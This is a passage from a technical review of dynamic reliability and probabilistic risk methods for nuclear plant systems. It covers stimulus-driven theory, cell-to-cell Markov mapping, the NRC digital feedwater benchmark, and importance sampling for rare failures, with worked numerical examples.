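*The Importance of Accident Time Evolution in Regulatory Safety Assessment*, a publication of Spain's Nuclear Safety Council, explains why the council simplified the stimulus-driven theory. The theory was general but hard to apply in engineering, where much work had already gone into event trees, fault trees and models of plant physics. A regulator also has to check the analyses that plant operators submit, which use those older methods. The result, the Theory of Stimulated Dynamics, works with existing models. One of its applications is random hydrogen ignition in a containment building after a medium-sized pipe break.

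The simpler version follows one accident path at a time. Once the sequence and timing of events are fixed, a simulation gives the temperature and pressure at every moment, so a failure rate that depends on them becomes a known function of time, which the semi-Markov equations can handle. An event can happen only on paths that activate its stimulus, which rules out many paths. Without this restriction, the method would take far too much computation.

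In this theory, a safety action can fail in three ways: its stimulus never activates, the operator does not call for the system, or the system fails when called. An event tree that confuses the first with the third can greatly underestimate how often damage occurs. Suppose a path ends in damage and the tree lists a relief valve on it as failed, with probability 0.01. If the pressure on that path never reaches the valve's setpoint, the valve is not required to open, so the path's frequency should not be multiplied by 0.01. Damage by that path is then a hundred times more frequent than the tree indicates. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues consider results unacceptable for regulation if they take credit for a system whose stimulus never activated.

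*Probabilistic Dynamics for Integrated Analysis of Accident Sequences considering Uncertain Events* takes a different approach to practical use. It keeps the stimulus and delay, and combines non-Markovian simulation with an analysis of uncertainty.

### History as part of the state

Any of these models becomes Markov again if the state includes enough of the past. For a semi-Markov process, the time $s$ since entering the mode is enough. It behaves like the component's age in Mercier and Roussignol's example, except that it drops to zero at every transition. With $\pi(x,i,s,t)$ as the density over the enlarged state,

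$$\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial s}+\nabla\cdot(f_i\,\pi)=-\lambda_i(x,s)\,\pi,$$

$$\pi(x,i,0,t)=\sum_{j\neq i}\int_0^\infty p(j\to i\,|\,x,s)\,\pi(x,j,s,t)\,ds.$$

The first equation is the balance of transport and loss from the earlier theory, with the clock as an extra direction of transport. The gain now appears in the second equation, because every system that enters a mode starts with its clock at zero. In the stimulus-driven theory, the state has to record which stimuli are active and for how long each has been so.

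A model can store accumulated damage instead of a time, as *Traditional Markovian Modeling vs. Cumulative Damage Modeling* (Youngblood and Fleming, 2026) does for components such as pipes. A pipe passes from new to degraded to failed as its damage crosses successive thresholds. If damage grows in proportion to time and the thresholds are drawn from exponential distributions, with a new draw after each repair, the results match those of a Markov model. Constructing a PDMP path involves the same device, a random threshold for the accumulated intensity.

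Other thresholds behave very differently. In Youngblood and Fleming's example, pipes become degraded at a Markov rate of 0.0004 per unit of time, so the mean time to degrade is 2,500. At that rate, a third of the pipes would degrade by time 1,000, and without repairs 14% would still be new at time 5,000. With sharp thresholds, nearly all the pipes degrade at around the same time.

The stored damage can also be used to time inspections better. In a simulation where random shocks add to the damage, nearly 10% of the pipes have failed by the end of the period if inspections come at an average rate, about 80 per pipe. If the estimated damage triggers the inspections instead, about 1% have failed, with far fewer inspections. This is close to a best case, because Youngblood and Fleming assume that the estimate equals the actual damage.

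The drawback is that adding clocks greatly increases the number of states. If an analyst divides each of the tank's two process variables into 50 intervals, every mode has 2,500 combinations. Adding two clocks, divided the same way, raises this to 6.25 million. *Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* (Dengler, Carnevali and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that the number of non-exponential timers running at once limits exact analysis.

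Extra modes can sometimes replace a clock. The operator's gamma-distributed delay is the sum of four consecutive stages, each with a constant rate and a mean of 7.5 minutes. A model that records the operator's current stage is therefore Markov without a clock, but it has four times as many modes while the alarm is active. A delay that varies less needs more stages, and one with a standard deviation a tenth of its mean needs 100.

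In the extreme case, the state could contain the complete history. The Markov property would then hold automatically, but hardly any two systems would be in the same state, so records of past failures would be little help in predicting the next one unless the analyst assumed that some histories were alike. It is hard to find a few variables that contain everything in the past that affects the future. An AI agent's context raises the same problem because it is a stored history of the run.

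### Digital components

Digital instruments store part of their own history. A temperature transmitter may keep its last reading, apply a correction it calculated earlier, or exchange data with another transmitter. Besides their deviation variables $e$, which drift at random, Brissaud and colleagues therefore add data variables $y$ for everything the instruments compute, store or send:

$$y(t)=y_i\big(x(t),\,y(t^-),\,e(t),\,t\big).$$

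Here $y(t^-)$ is the value just before $t$. If a transmitter freezes when the coolant is at 890 K, it keeps reporting 890 K however hot the coolant becomes. Its reading then depends on the previous reading and cannot be worked out from the current temperature and the transmitter's failed mode alone. Data variables cannot change a temperature directly, but they affect the plant by changing the mode, for example when a high reading leads a controller to shut down the reactor.

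The calculations advance time in short steps, and all changes, including the drift, occur as jumps at the end of a step. The state at the end of each step depends only on the state at its beginning and on fresh random numbers, so Brissaud and colleagues classify the whole model as a piecewise-deterministic process.

They tested it on a simplified fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, a benchmark that Devooght and Smidts had also used. The sodium flows through two channels, each with a temperature transmitter. At the start, the sodium is at 873 K and the pump is already degraded. The controllers should shut the reactor down if a temperature reading exceeds 923 K or the flow falls too low. The transmitters can freeze or drift up or down. A transmitter freezes about 30% faster at 923 K than at 873 K, and twice as fast if the other one has already frozen.

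Each transmitter compares the rate at which its reading is changing with the rate that the physical equations predict. If only one of the two transmitters looks wrong, it corrects its reading by the difference between the two readings. If neither looks wrong, both keep their earlier corrections. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated histories with this feature and 1,000 without it.

| Outcome | Without correction | With correction |
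|---|---|---|
| Under control | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Unnecessary shutdown (both channels below 918 K) | 49.3% | 39.3% |
| Hazardous event (a channel above 933 K for more than 5 seconds) | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Brissaud and colleagues conclude that the correction prevents unnecessary shutdowns but slightly increases the number of hazardous events. The reduction in shutdowns is clear, since the difference of 100 is about four and a half times its standard error. The increase in hazardous events, from 16 to 23, could easily have arisen by chance. Establishing whether the feature makes the reactor less safe would take many more histories.

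*Dynamic reliability of digital-based transmitters* (Brissaud, Smidts and colleagues, 2011) later developed the framework into a general model of these transmitters, described with a Petri net. In the fast-reactor study, the net has one place for each set of variables, so the diagram grows only in proportion to the number of sets. The number of possible states still multiplies with every variable added, but simulation avoids having to list them.

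## Dividing the state space into cells

Cell-to-cell mapping, unlike simulation, lists a system's possible states. It divides the range of each process variable into intervals, which together cut the state space into cells. The probability density of the earlier equations then becomes a finite list of probabilities, one for each combination of mode and cell. *Computer-Assisted Markov Failure Modeling of Process Control Systems* (Aldemir, 1987) starts from the failure and repair rates of the control units and the differential equations for the process variables. A program turns these into a Markov chain with discrete time steps.

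### The algorithm

Let $p_{i,a}(k)$ be the probability that after $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$ the system is in mode $i$ and its process variables are in cell $a$. NRC's 2007 report on digital control systems sets out the procedure, which comes to six steps:

1. Divide the process variables into cells. Every setpoint and every top-event threshold must lie on a boundary between cells, since otherwise it would be unclear whether a system in that cell had crossed it. Cells beyond a top-event threshold are absorbing, so the system never leaves them.
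2. Divide each cell into $M$ equal subcells and put a sample point in the middle of each.
3. For each mode, follow the differential equations from every sample point for one time step, with the mode held fixed.
4. Count where the points land. If $A$ of the $M$ points that start in cell $a$ end in cell $b$, the probability of that move in mode $i$ is $g_i(a\to b)=A/M$.
5. Find the probability $h(i\to j\,|\,a\to b)$ that the components change from mode $i$ to mode $j$ during the step. If they fail independently, this is the product of their separate probabilities. It may depend on the cells, so hot liquid can raise the failure rate.
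6. Multiply the two and update every probability:

$$p_{j,b}(k+1)=\sum_i\sum_a h(i\to j\,|\,a\to b)\;g_i(a\to b)\;p_{i,a}(k).$$

The products $h\times g$ form the transition matrix. If the physics does not change over time, the program builds the matrix once and reuses it at every step. The probability that a top event has occurred by step $k$ is the total probability in its absorbing cells at that step.

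### One pump and three cells

Suppose the vessel from the earlier sections has one pump left and its liquid starts at 40 °C. The liquid warms by 1 °C per hour while the pump works and by 5 °C per hour once it fails. The top event occurs when the liquid reaches 100 °C. Cell A covers 40–60 °C, B covers 60–80 °C and C covers 80–100 °C. The calculation uses 4-hour time steps and five sample points per cell.

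The points in cell A are at 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58 °C. While the pump works, each warms by 4 °C, so only the last one leaves the cell. The vessel therefore stays in A with probability 0.8 and moves to B with probability 0.2. When the pump has failed, every point warms by 20 °C and moves to the next cell.

The pump's average failure rate is 0.0047 per hour in cell A, 0.0127 in B and 0.0345 in C. Its chance of failing within one step is then 1.9%, 5.0% and 12.9%. After the first step, the vessel is

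- in A with the pump working, with probability 0.8 × 0.981 = 78.5%,
- in B with the pump working, with probability 0.2 × 0.981 = 19.6%,
- in A with the pump failed, with probability 0.8 × 0.019 = 1.5%, or
- in B with the pump failed, with probability 0.2 × 0.019 = 0.4%.

Repeating the update gives the probability of overheating at later times. The exact probability is available for comparison, because the time at which the pump fails determines when the liquid reaches 100 °C.

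| Hour | Exact probability of overheating | Three cells, 4-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| 24 | 5.9% | 20% |
| 40 | 23% | 50% |
| 60 | 100% | 78% |

Dividing the state space into cells makes the calculated probability of overheating far too high for the first two days and too low after that. By hour 60 all the vessels have reached 100 °C, even those whose pumps never failed, but the Markov chain still puts 22% of them below that temperature.

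### Why the cells spread probability

The error comes from treating the probability as uniform within each cell. A vessel that has just entered cell B is at 60 °C, but at the next step the method treats it as equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 80 °C, which gives it a one-in-five chance of moving on to C one step later. A vessel with a working pump needs 60 hours to cross all three cells, but in the Markov chain it can cross them in three steps, or 12 hours.

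The size of this false spread follows from a short calculation. Let the variable move at a constant speed $v$ through cells of width $\Delta x$, and let $r=v\,\Delta t/\Delta x$ be the fraction of a cell that it crosses in one step, with $r$ no greater than 1. At each step the chain moves to the next cell with probability $r$. The number of cells crossed in $k$ steps therefore has a binomial distribution with variance $k\,r(1-r)$. Converted to distance, with $t=k\,\Delta t$, the standard deviation is

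$$\sqrt{v\,t\,\Delta x\,(1-r)}.$$

The correct value is zero, because all vessels with a working pump warm together. The table gives the false spread for such vessels after 60 hours, assuming enough sample points to determine $r$ exactly.

| Cell width | Time step | Fraction crossed per step, $r$ | False spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 4 hours | 0.2 | 31 °C |
| 20 °C | 1 hour | 0.05 | 34 °C |
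| 5 °C | 1 hour | 0.2 | 15 °C |
| 1 °C | 12 minutes | 0.2 | 7 °C |
| 1 °C | 1 hour | 1 | 0 |

Shortening the time step alone makes the spread worse, because the method redistributes the probability within each cell more often. With cells of 1 °C and steps of 1 hour, the liquid crosses exactly one cell per step, or five if the pump has failed. The results then match the exact values in the earlier table at every hour. This works because the faster speed is a whole multiple of the slower one. In most systems the speed varies with the state, so no single time step suits every cell.

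NRC warns that the system may also be unable to leave its current cell if the step is too short for the chosen cells. In the example, a step of 1 hour takes the hottest sample point only from 58 to 59 °C, so no point leaves cell A and a vessel with a working pump never warms. A step of 2.5 hours makes the liquid warm too fast, in effect at 1.6 °C per hour, because one point in five still leaves the cell when only one in eight should. More sample points reduce both errors but require more simulation.

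Long steps also cause problems, because the method assumes that components change state only at the end of a step. A pump that fails one minute into a 4-hour step therefore keeps cooling the liquid in the model until the step ends.

NRC relates the uniform distribution to real uncertainty about the physical model and the measurements. That uncertainty would justify a cell about as wide as a thermometer's error, but not the spread in the table, which grows with time and depends on the analyst's choice of cells.

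A last condition is that two trajectories in the same mode must not reach the same point at the same time and then move in different directions, as they could if the process variables leave out something that affects the motion. If this happens, the cell and the mode no longer determine what happens next, and the chain loses the Markov property. NRC expects small enough cells to avoid this in most systems.

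### Keeping the mode and the cell together

The list of probabilities needs an entry for every pair of mode and cell. A simpler calculation keeps separate lists for components and process variables, but separating them can remove the effect the analyst is looking for.

In *Models for the Reliability Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2016), Pinto, Gomes and colleagues apply the technique to the water level in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbine. They use six cells, four sample points per cell and a step of 10 hours. The valve that admits water sticks open or closed at a combined rate of 0.000034 per hour. Their formula weights the moves out of every cell by the same overall probability of each component state. It does not account for the fact that a generator whose level is already too high should be much more likely than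 average to have a valve stuck open. If the level takes two steps to reach the failure threshold, the calculation in effect requires the valve to be stuck on two independent occasions.

This probably explains why the published chance of failure by hour 30 is only 0.000005%. The valve alone has a 0.03% chance of sticking in the first 10 hours, and once it sticks, the level should rise or fall continuously.

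### Continuous time and finite volumes

Béatrice Tombuyses and Aldemir developed a continuous-time version in the 1990s, which removes the time step. Probability flows from each cell to its neighbours at a constant rate. For one process variable, the rate is the speed at the boundary divided by the cell's width. For several variables,

$$r_i(a\to b)=\frac{1}{|V_a|}\int_{S_{ab}}\max\big(f_i(x)\cdot n,\,0\big)\,dS,$$

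where $|V_a|$ is the volume of cell $a$, $S_{ab}$ is the face it shares with $b$, and $n$ is the direction from $a$ to $b$. The probabilities then follow ordinary differential equations:

$$\frac{dp_{i,a}}{dt}=\sum_b\big[r_i(b\to a)\,p_{i,b}-r_i(a\to b)\,p_{i,a}\big]+\sum_{j\neq i}\big[\lambda_{ji}(a)\,p_{j,a}-\lambda_{ij}(a)\,p_{i,a}\big].$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}(a)$ is the average transition rate from mode $i$ to mode $j$ in cell $a$. In the vessel, probability flows from A to B at 0.05 per hour while the pump works and at 0.25 per hour after it fails.

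This version cannot trap the system, and components can fail at any moment. Standard software solves the equations and adjusts its step to control the error. But the false spread is now at its largest, because $r$ is effectively zero. The time spent in each cell has an exponential distribution, so a vessel may cross a cell almost immediately. If the pump never failed, the chance of crossing all three cells in 12 hours would be 2.3%, compared with 0.8% with 4-hour steps. Using smaller cells reduces the false spread.

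We can get the same equations by integrating the balance of transport, loss and gain over each cell and replacing the density at a boundary with the average in the cell upstream. This is the simplest kind of finite volume scheme. If a variable moves at constant speed and crosses less than one cell per step, the scheme gives the same numbers as cell-to-cell mapping with exact fractions. For longer steps, the sample points in cell-to-cell mapping can jump over several cells, but the simplest finite volume schemes produce negative probabilities.

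The connection is useful because mathematicians have proved that finite volume schemes converge (see the section on piecewise-deterministic processes). The false spread is consistent with these proofs because it disappears as the cells shrink. It disappears slowly, though, since halving it requires cells a quarter as wide.

### How the number of states grows

With $d$ process variables and $m$ intervals for each, there are $m^d$ cells. The number of modes is the product of the number of states of each component. The number of entries in the list is the number of cells times the number of modes, and the number of entries in the transition matrix is the square of that.

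The feedwater control system that NRC used as a benchmark has 14 components: five sensors, a pump, two valves, four controllers and two computers. Each has between two and seven states, which gives 100,018,800 combinations. NRC reduced this to 76,800 by treating sensor failures as failures of the computers that read them, and by merging the pump and valves with their controllers. The worked example in the 2007 report keeps only a backup computer and one valve, which together have seven combinations of states, and divides each of four process variables into three intervals. The table extends that example.

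| Component combinations | Intervals per variable | Cells | States | Matrix entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 81 | 569 | 324 thousand |
| 7 | 10 | 10,000 | 70,002 | 4.9 billion |
| 76,800 | 3 | 81 | 6.2 million | 39 trillion |
| 76,800 | 10 | 10,000 | 768 million | 590 thousand trillion |

A system can reach only a few cells in one step, so most entries are zero, and a program need not store the zeros. But it still has to simulate every sample point in every cell and mode. The work needed for accuracy also grows as variables are added. With four variables, halving the false spread requires cells a quarter as wide, which multiplies their number by 256. Keeping $r$ the same also requires four times as many steps, so the total work increases about a thousand times.

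### The feedwater benchmark

The benchmark resembles the control system of an operating pressurized water reactor. A digital controller is meant to keep the water level in a steam generator within 2 inches of a setpoint. The two top events are the level falling more than 24 inches below the setpoint, where the reactor may lose its means of removing heat, and rising more than 30 inches above it. The controller uses the feedwater pump and a main valve above 15% of full power, and it uses a smaller bypass valve below that. If the main computer fails, a backup takes over.

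The example in the 2007 report begins just after a turbine has shut down, with the main computer already failed. It shows how to build the matrix but does not test the feedback loop central to dynamic reliability, because the failure rates do not depend on the process variables.

NRC's *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies* (2009) modelled the full controller. The model covers a 24-hour manoeuvre in which the reactor rises from 70% to 78% power over 8 hours, stays there for 8 hours, and returns to 70% over the last 8. The analysts reduced 92,160 component combinations to 3,000 by merging those with similar effects on the water level. The failure rates came from databases and from experiments in which engineers inserted faults into the control system. The table gives the main results.

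| Cause | Level too low, per 10,000 manoeuvres | Level too high, per 10,000 manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Main valve sticks | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| Controllers lose power | 1.15 | – |
| Computers freeze their output | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| All causes | 4.96 | 7.46 |

The outcome depends on the order of events and the starting water level. If the valve sticks while power is rising, too little water enters to replace the steam and the level falls. If it sticks later, too much water enters once power drops. But according to the NRC, a valve that sticks during the rise may lead to high water instead of low if the level begins 1% below normal.

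A hand calculation reproduces the largest figures. The valve sticks at a rate of 0.000042 per hour, which gives 3.4 failures per 10,000 manoeuvres in the first 8 hours and 6.7 in the remaining 16. The power supply fails at a rate of 0.0000048 per hour, which gives 1.15 per 10,000 over the whole day. The three single failures in the table account for about 98% of the low-level probability and 99% of the high-level one. The simulator was needed to find out which failure leads to which top event. Once that is known, an ordinary event tree that splits the day after 8 hours would give nearly the same totals.

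The benchmark is also a weak test of how well cells approximate a moving process variable. The model uses one 8-hour step for each phase and divides the water level into only three ranges, two of which are the top events. It uses three starting levels within 2 inches of the setpoint to represent the whole allowed range.

A separate team analysed the same manoeuvre with the dynamic flowgraph methodology, which represents a system as a network of variables with a few values each. For low water during the first phase, this method gave 4.19 failures per 10,000 manoeuvres and cell-to-cell mapping gave 4.15. For high water, the flowgraph method gave 6.68 and cell-to-cell mapping gave 7.40, after the flowgraph team added an earlier phase it had initially left out. The teams worked independently but used the same failure rates, so the agreement supports their logic but not the data. Neither model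 includes software design errors.

### Adding the results to a plant risk model

The NRC intended dynamic methods only for the few systems in a nuclear plant that need them. An analyst would put the results into the plant's existing event trees and fault trees. Mandelli, Aldemir and colleagues (2008) did this in *Markov/CCMT modeling of the benchmark system and incorporation of the results*. They converted the Markov chain into dynamic event trees and loaded these into SAPHIRE, a standard program for event-tree and fault-tree models.

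The failure of the dynamic system can enter the plant model in three places: as the event that starts an accident, as a heading in an event tree, or as an event inside a fault tree. In the 2009 report, the analysts added it to the tree for a turbine shutdown. SAPHIRE stores a single probability for each event and cannot handle one that depends on earlier failures, so they gave each failure sequence an extra "tag" event with the probability of the whole sequence and set the probabilities of the individual failures to 1. This gives correct totals but makes some standard measures of component importance wrong. For example, Birnbaum importance compares the risk when a component certainly fails with the risk when it certainly works. That calculation requires the component's own probability, which is now included only in the tag's probability.

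In the existing model, accidents in which the main feedwater system fails mechanically lead to core damage 1.26 times per million years of operation. Low-water failures of the digital controller add another 0.21. These frequencies are in the same ratio as the failure probabilities of the two systems, 0.0031 for the mechanical system and 0.0005 for the controller, so the plant model uses only the controller's total failure probability, not the timing. That probability comes from the high-power manoeuvre, although the reactor would be at low power after a turbine shutdown. NRC presents the result as a demonstration and says it is too early to conclude whether digital upgrades raise or lower a plant's risk.

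The 2009 report also found no conclusive results on whether the dynamic interactions matter much to the risk. Another NRC report indicates that event trees, fault trees and ordinary Markov models also appear useful for digital systems, though with limitations. *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2009) took that approach with a similar system.

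### Searching backward from the top event

An analyst can find the causes of one top event by using the transition matrix in reverse. The analyst starts from the absorbing cell for that event, finds every state that can reach it in one step, then every state that can reach those, and so on. This leaves out states that don't lead to the event.

In 2009 the available backward algorithm was not practical for a model as large as the feedwater controller. Jun Yang and Aldemir published a more efficient one in 2016. The principle is easy to see in the vessel. Going back three steps from overheating at hour 12, the search finds three paths from cell A with the pump working:

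| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| The pump works throughout | 0.75% |
| The pump fails in the first step | 0.37% |
| The pump fails in the second step | 0.19% |

These add up to the 1.3% found by running forward. But the leading path is physically impossible, since a vessel with a working pump needs 60 hours to reach 100 °C. With cells this coarse, false spread inflates the total and also puts an accident that cannot happen at the top of the list of causes, so an analyst should check the leading paths by simulating them directly.

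Working backward also gives the committor of every state, which is the probability of reaching the top event from that state before the mission ends. For a 12-hour mission with a working pump, it is 1.3% from cell A, 17% from B and 61% from C. These values contain the same false spread, but they still rank the states correctly by danger, which is enough to guide a simulation towards the histories that lead to the top event.

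## Simulating rare failures

Labeau (1996) turned to simulation because the equations for a realistic system are too large to solve directly. The fraction of simulated histories that reach the top event estimates its probability. But if the top event is rare, nearly every simulated history ends safely and gives little information about how failures happen.

### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

Let $P$ be the probability of the top event and $N$ the number of independent paths. The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. Divided by $P$, this is close to $1/\sqrt{NP}$ when $P$ is small. A relative error of 10% therefore requires $NP=100$, or

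$$N=\frac{100}{P}.$$

The simulation has to produce about 100 failures. The two-pump vessel has a 1.1% probability of losing both pumps within 60 hours, so about 9,000 paths are enough. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 needs ten million paths.

*On the optimal importance process for piecewise deterministic Markov process* (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2017) reports simulating a simple heated room in 0.022 seconds per path. At that speed, ten million paths take 61 hours. The general-purpose simulator for the heated tank took 23 hours for 100,000 histories, so ten million would take more than three months.

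The heated-room study and much of the later work described here aimed to speed up EDF's PyCATSHOO software, which solves the differential equations numerically and estimates reliability from random paths. *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis* (Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues, 2022) states that solving these equations takes most of the computing time for large industrial systems.

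### Thinning

To draw a jump time, the construction described earlier adds up the intensity along the flow until the total reaches a random threshold. Thinning avoids the adding up. It needs only a constant $\bar\lambda$ that the true intensity never exceeds before the next boundary:

1. Propose a jump after a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with rate $\bar\lambda$.
2. If the flow reaches the boundary first, make the forced jump.
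3. Otherwise, compute the state $z$ at the proposed time and accept the jump with probability $\lambda(z)/\bar\lambda$.
4. If the proposal fails, continue along the flow from $z$ and propose again.

In a short interval $\Delta t$, the chance of proposing a jump and accepting it is $\bar\lambda\,\Delta t\times\lambda(z)/\bar\lambda=\lambda(z)\,\Delta t$, which is the correct probability. So thinning is exact, apart from any error in the flow.

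With one pump working, the liquid in the vessel warms from 20 °C to the safety switch's 60 °C threshold in 40 hours. The pump's failure rate is highest at 60 °C, at 0.0074 per hour, so that rate can serve as $\bar\lambda$. A jump proposed at hour 10, when the liquid is at 30 °C, has a 22% chance of being accepted, and one proposed at hour 35 has a 78% chance. In 74% of paths, no jump is proposed in the 40 hours, and the program can go straight to the boundary.

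Chennetier and colleagues chose thinning because it makes few calls to the code that computes the flow. It loses this advantage if the bound is much too high, because many proposals are then rejected. Setting the bound too low is worse, because the simulated components then fail less often than they should.

### The fast-reactor study

Thinning reduces the computation needed for each path but not the number of paths. Reducing that number requires biased sampling, in which the simulation produces failures more often than the real system does and then corrects for the difference.

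Smidts and Devooght (1992) simulated an accident in the primary circuit of a fast reactor, with failure rates that depended on the physical variables. This was an early application of probabilistic dynamics to a realistic problem, and the reactor was the sodium-cooled benchmark that Brissaud and colleagues later simplified. Smidts and Devooght estimated the probability of failure and the distributions of the times to failure and to success. They also compared biased and unbiased versions of their Monte Carlo algorithm, and versions with and without vector processing.

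Tombuyses, DeLuca and Smidts (1998) considered biasing necessary for such problems. Most research had tried to improve simulations that run forward in time, so they studied one that runs backward, based on the adjoint equation.

### Importance sampling

The standard form of biased sampling is importance sampling. Let $f$ be the probability density of a path under the true model and $g$ its density under an altered one. If $D$ is the set of paths that reach the top event, then

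$$P=\int_D f\,d\zeta=\int_D\frac{f}{g}\,g\,d\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the measure used to add up over paths. The analyst simulates $N$ paths from the altered model, gives each one that reaches the top event the weight $W=f/g$, gives the others zero, and takes the average. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every failing path that the true model can.

The altered model may differ from the true one only in its jumps. If it warmed the liquid faster or moved a setpoint, its paths would be impossible under the true model and the ratio $f/g$ would be useless. Earlier users of importance sampling had not proved that this ratio always exists for processes with forced jumps. Chraibi and colleagues did so by constructing a suitable $\zeta$.

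With an altered intensity $\lambda'$ and kernel $Q'$, the path density given earlier leads to

$$W=\prod_{k=0}^{n}e^{H'_k-H_k}\times\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\left(\frac{\lambda(z_k^-)}{\lambda'(z_k^-)}\right)^{r_k}\frac{Q(z_k^-,z_{k+1})}{Q'(z_k^-,z_{k+1})},$$

where $H'_k$ is the altered intensity accumulated over stretch $k$.

In the two-pump vessel without a safety switch, an analyst might multiply the rate of the first failure by 30, from 0.002 to 0.06 per hour, and the rate of the second by 8 at every temperature. In one simulated path, one pump could fail at hour 20 and the other at hour 50.

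- The first failure is 30 times as frequent in the simulation. But both pumps last 20 hours in only 30% of simulated paths, compared with 96% in reality. This contributes a factor of $\frac{1}{30}\times\frac{0.96}{0.30}=0.106$.
- The second failure is 8 times as frequent. The remaining pump survives 30 hours of warming with probability 0.57 in the simulation and 0.93 in reality, which contributes $\frac18\times\frac{0.93}{0.57}=0.204$.

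The path's weight is the product, 0.022. About 70% of the simulated paths now lose both pumps, up from 1.1%, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 100 paths instead of 9,000.

Stronger biasing can be much worse. If the analyst multiplies the second failure rate by 30 as well, the simulation needs about 6,000 paths. The remaining pump then nearly always fails early, while the liquid is still cool, although in reality it mostly fails late, when the liquid is hot. The simulation rarely produces these late failures, and they have large weights, up to 71 for an event whose probability is 0.011. A short simulation will probably miss them and give an estimate and an error bar that are both too small.

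### The best jump rates

The best altered model is derived from how failing histories behave. Let $U(z,t)$ be the committor, the probability that a system in state $z$ at time $t$ reaches the top event before the mission ends. Let $U^-(z,t)$ be the same probability given that the system jumps immediately, which is the average of $U$ over the possible states after the jump.

Of all histories at $z$ at time $t$, a fraction $U$ will reach the top event. A fraction $\lambda\,\Delta t\;U^-$ will jump within the next $\Delta t$ and then reach it. Among the histories that are going to fail, the jump rate is therefore

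$$\lambda^*(z,t)=\lambda(z)\,\frac{U^-(z,t)}{U(z,t)}.$$

If a jump now would make the top event ten times as likely, the simulation should make jumps ten times as frequent. By the same argument, the probability of jumping to a particular state $z'$ should be $Q(z,z')\,U(z',t)/U^-(z,t)$.

Chraibi and colleagues proved that these choices reduce the variance to zero. Between jumps, the backward equation gives $dU/dt=\lambda\,(U-U^-)=(\lambda-\lambda^*)\,U$ along the flow, so the survival factors in $g/f$ for one stretch multiply to the value of $U$ at its end divided by the value at its start. Each jump contributes the value of $U$ after it divided by the value before it. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value of $U$, which is 1, divided by its initial value, which is $P$. Every path reaches the top event and has weight $P$, so a single path gives the exact answer.

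For the two-pump vessel, direct integration gives the committor and so the best rates.

| State | True failure rate per hour | Committor before the failure | Committor after the failure | Factor | Best rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps working, hour 0 | 0.0020 | 1.13% | 31.7% | 28 | 0.056 |
| Both pumps working, hour 20 | 0.0020 | 0.33% | 12.0% | 36 | 0.072 |
| Both pumps working, hour 40 | 0.0020 | 0.056% | 3.4% | 60 | 0.120 |
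| One pump, partner just failed at hour 20 | 0.0010 | 12.0% | 100% | 8.3 | 0.0083 |
| The same pump at hour 50, liquid at 50 °C | 0.0045 | 5.6% | 100% | 18 | 0.079 |

The fixed factors of 30 and 8 worked well because they are close to the best factors for the early part of the mission. The best factors grow as the mission nears its end, because a history that will fail has less time left to do so.

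In practice nobody can use these rates exactly, because they require the committor everywhere, and its value at the initial state is $P$, the quantity the simulation is meant to estimate. An approximate committor is still useful. The weights correct for the approximation, so a poor one increases the variance of the estimate without changing its expected value. Only ratios of the committor matter, so a constant factor in the approximation has no effect.

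### Counting failed heaters

Chraibi and colleagues tested this on a room with three heaters. The outside temperature is −1.5 °C, and the heaters are meant to keep the room between 0.5 and 5.5 °C. The second heater starts only if the first has failed, and the third only if both others have. A heater can fail at any time, at a rate that rises slightly with the room's temperature. It also fails to start once in 100 attempts on average. The top event is the room's temperature falling below 0 °C.

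For failures and repairs at random times, they approximated the committor by $e^{\alpha b^2}$, where $b$ is the number of failed heaters. (A second parameter covers failures to start.) Because $b$ is squared, the simulation favours each further failure more strongly than the last. With the value they chose, $\alpha=0.915$, it multiplies the rate of a first failure by 2.5, a second by 16 and a third by 97, and slows repairs correspondingly. Repairs are much faster than failures in this system, so several heaters are likely to be out together only if their failures come in quick succession.

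They chose the parameters with the cross-entropy method, which is a way to find the altered model closest to the ideal one. The program runs simulations with trial values, collects some failing paths, finds the values that best fit those paths after weighting, and repeats. Here the search took three rounds, fewer than 2,300 paths in all, and about nine minutes.

| Method | Paths | Estimated probability | 95% confidence interval |
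|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000,000 | 1.3 in 100,000 | 1.07–1.51 |
| Importance sampling | 10,000 | 1.273 in 100,000 | 1.228–1.317 |
| Importance sampling | 1,000,000 | 1.288 in 100,000 | 1.283–1.292 |

A separate plain simulation with 100 million paths gave 1.29 in 100,000. Biasing the paths cut the variance per path by a factor of about 25,000, but each one took over three times as long to simulate. Allowing for the extra time, Chraibi and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose by a factor of about 7,000.

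The room is an easy case, because the heaters are identical and all three must fail. The paper recommends the method only for systems simple enough for the analyst to identify every type of failure in advance. Otherwise the simulation may favour one type so strongly that it never produces another, and the analyst may not be able to tell from the results that anything is missing. The cross-entropy method also tended to diverge when its starting values were poor.

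### The spent-fuel pool

In a larger system, a count of failures gives minor and vital components the same weight. Chennetier and colleagues used fault-tree analysis to tell them apart. It identifies minimal cut sets, which are groups of components just large enough to bring the system down if they all fail, and minimal path sets, which are groups just large enough to keep it running if they all work.

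The test system is a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel. Three cooling lines, each with three heat exchangers, carry the heat to an outside water source. The system has a general power supply, a diesel generator for each line, and a second water source that only the third line can use. It fails if the water boils and its level falls from 19 to 16 metres within 3,600 hours. An energy balance with the paper's parameter values gives about 22 hours from the loss of cooling to boiling, and another 25 hours for the level to fall 3 metres. Repair crews therefore have nearly two days, which a static fault tree would not account for.

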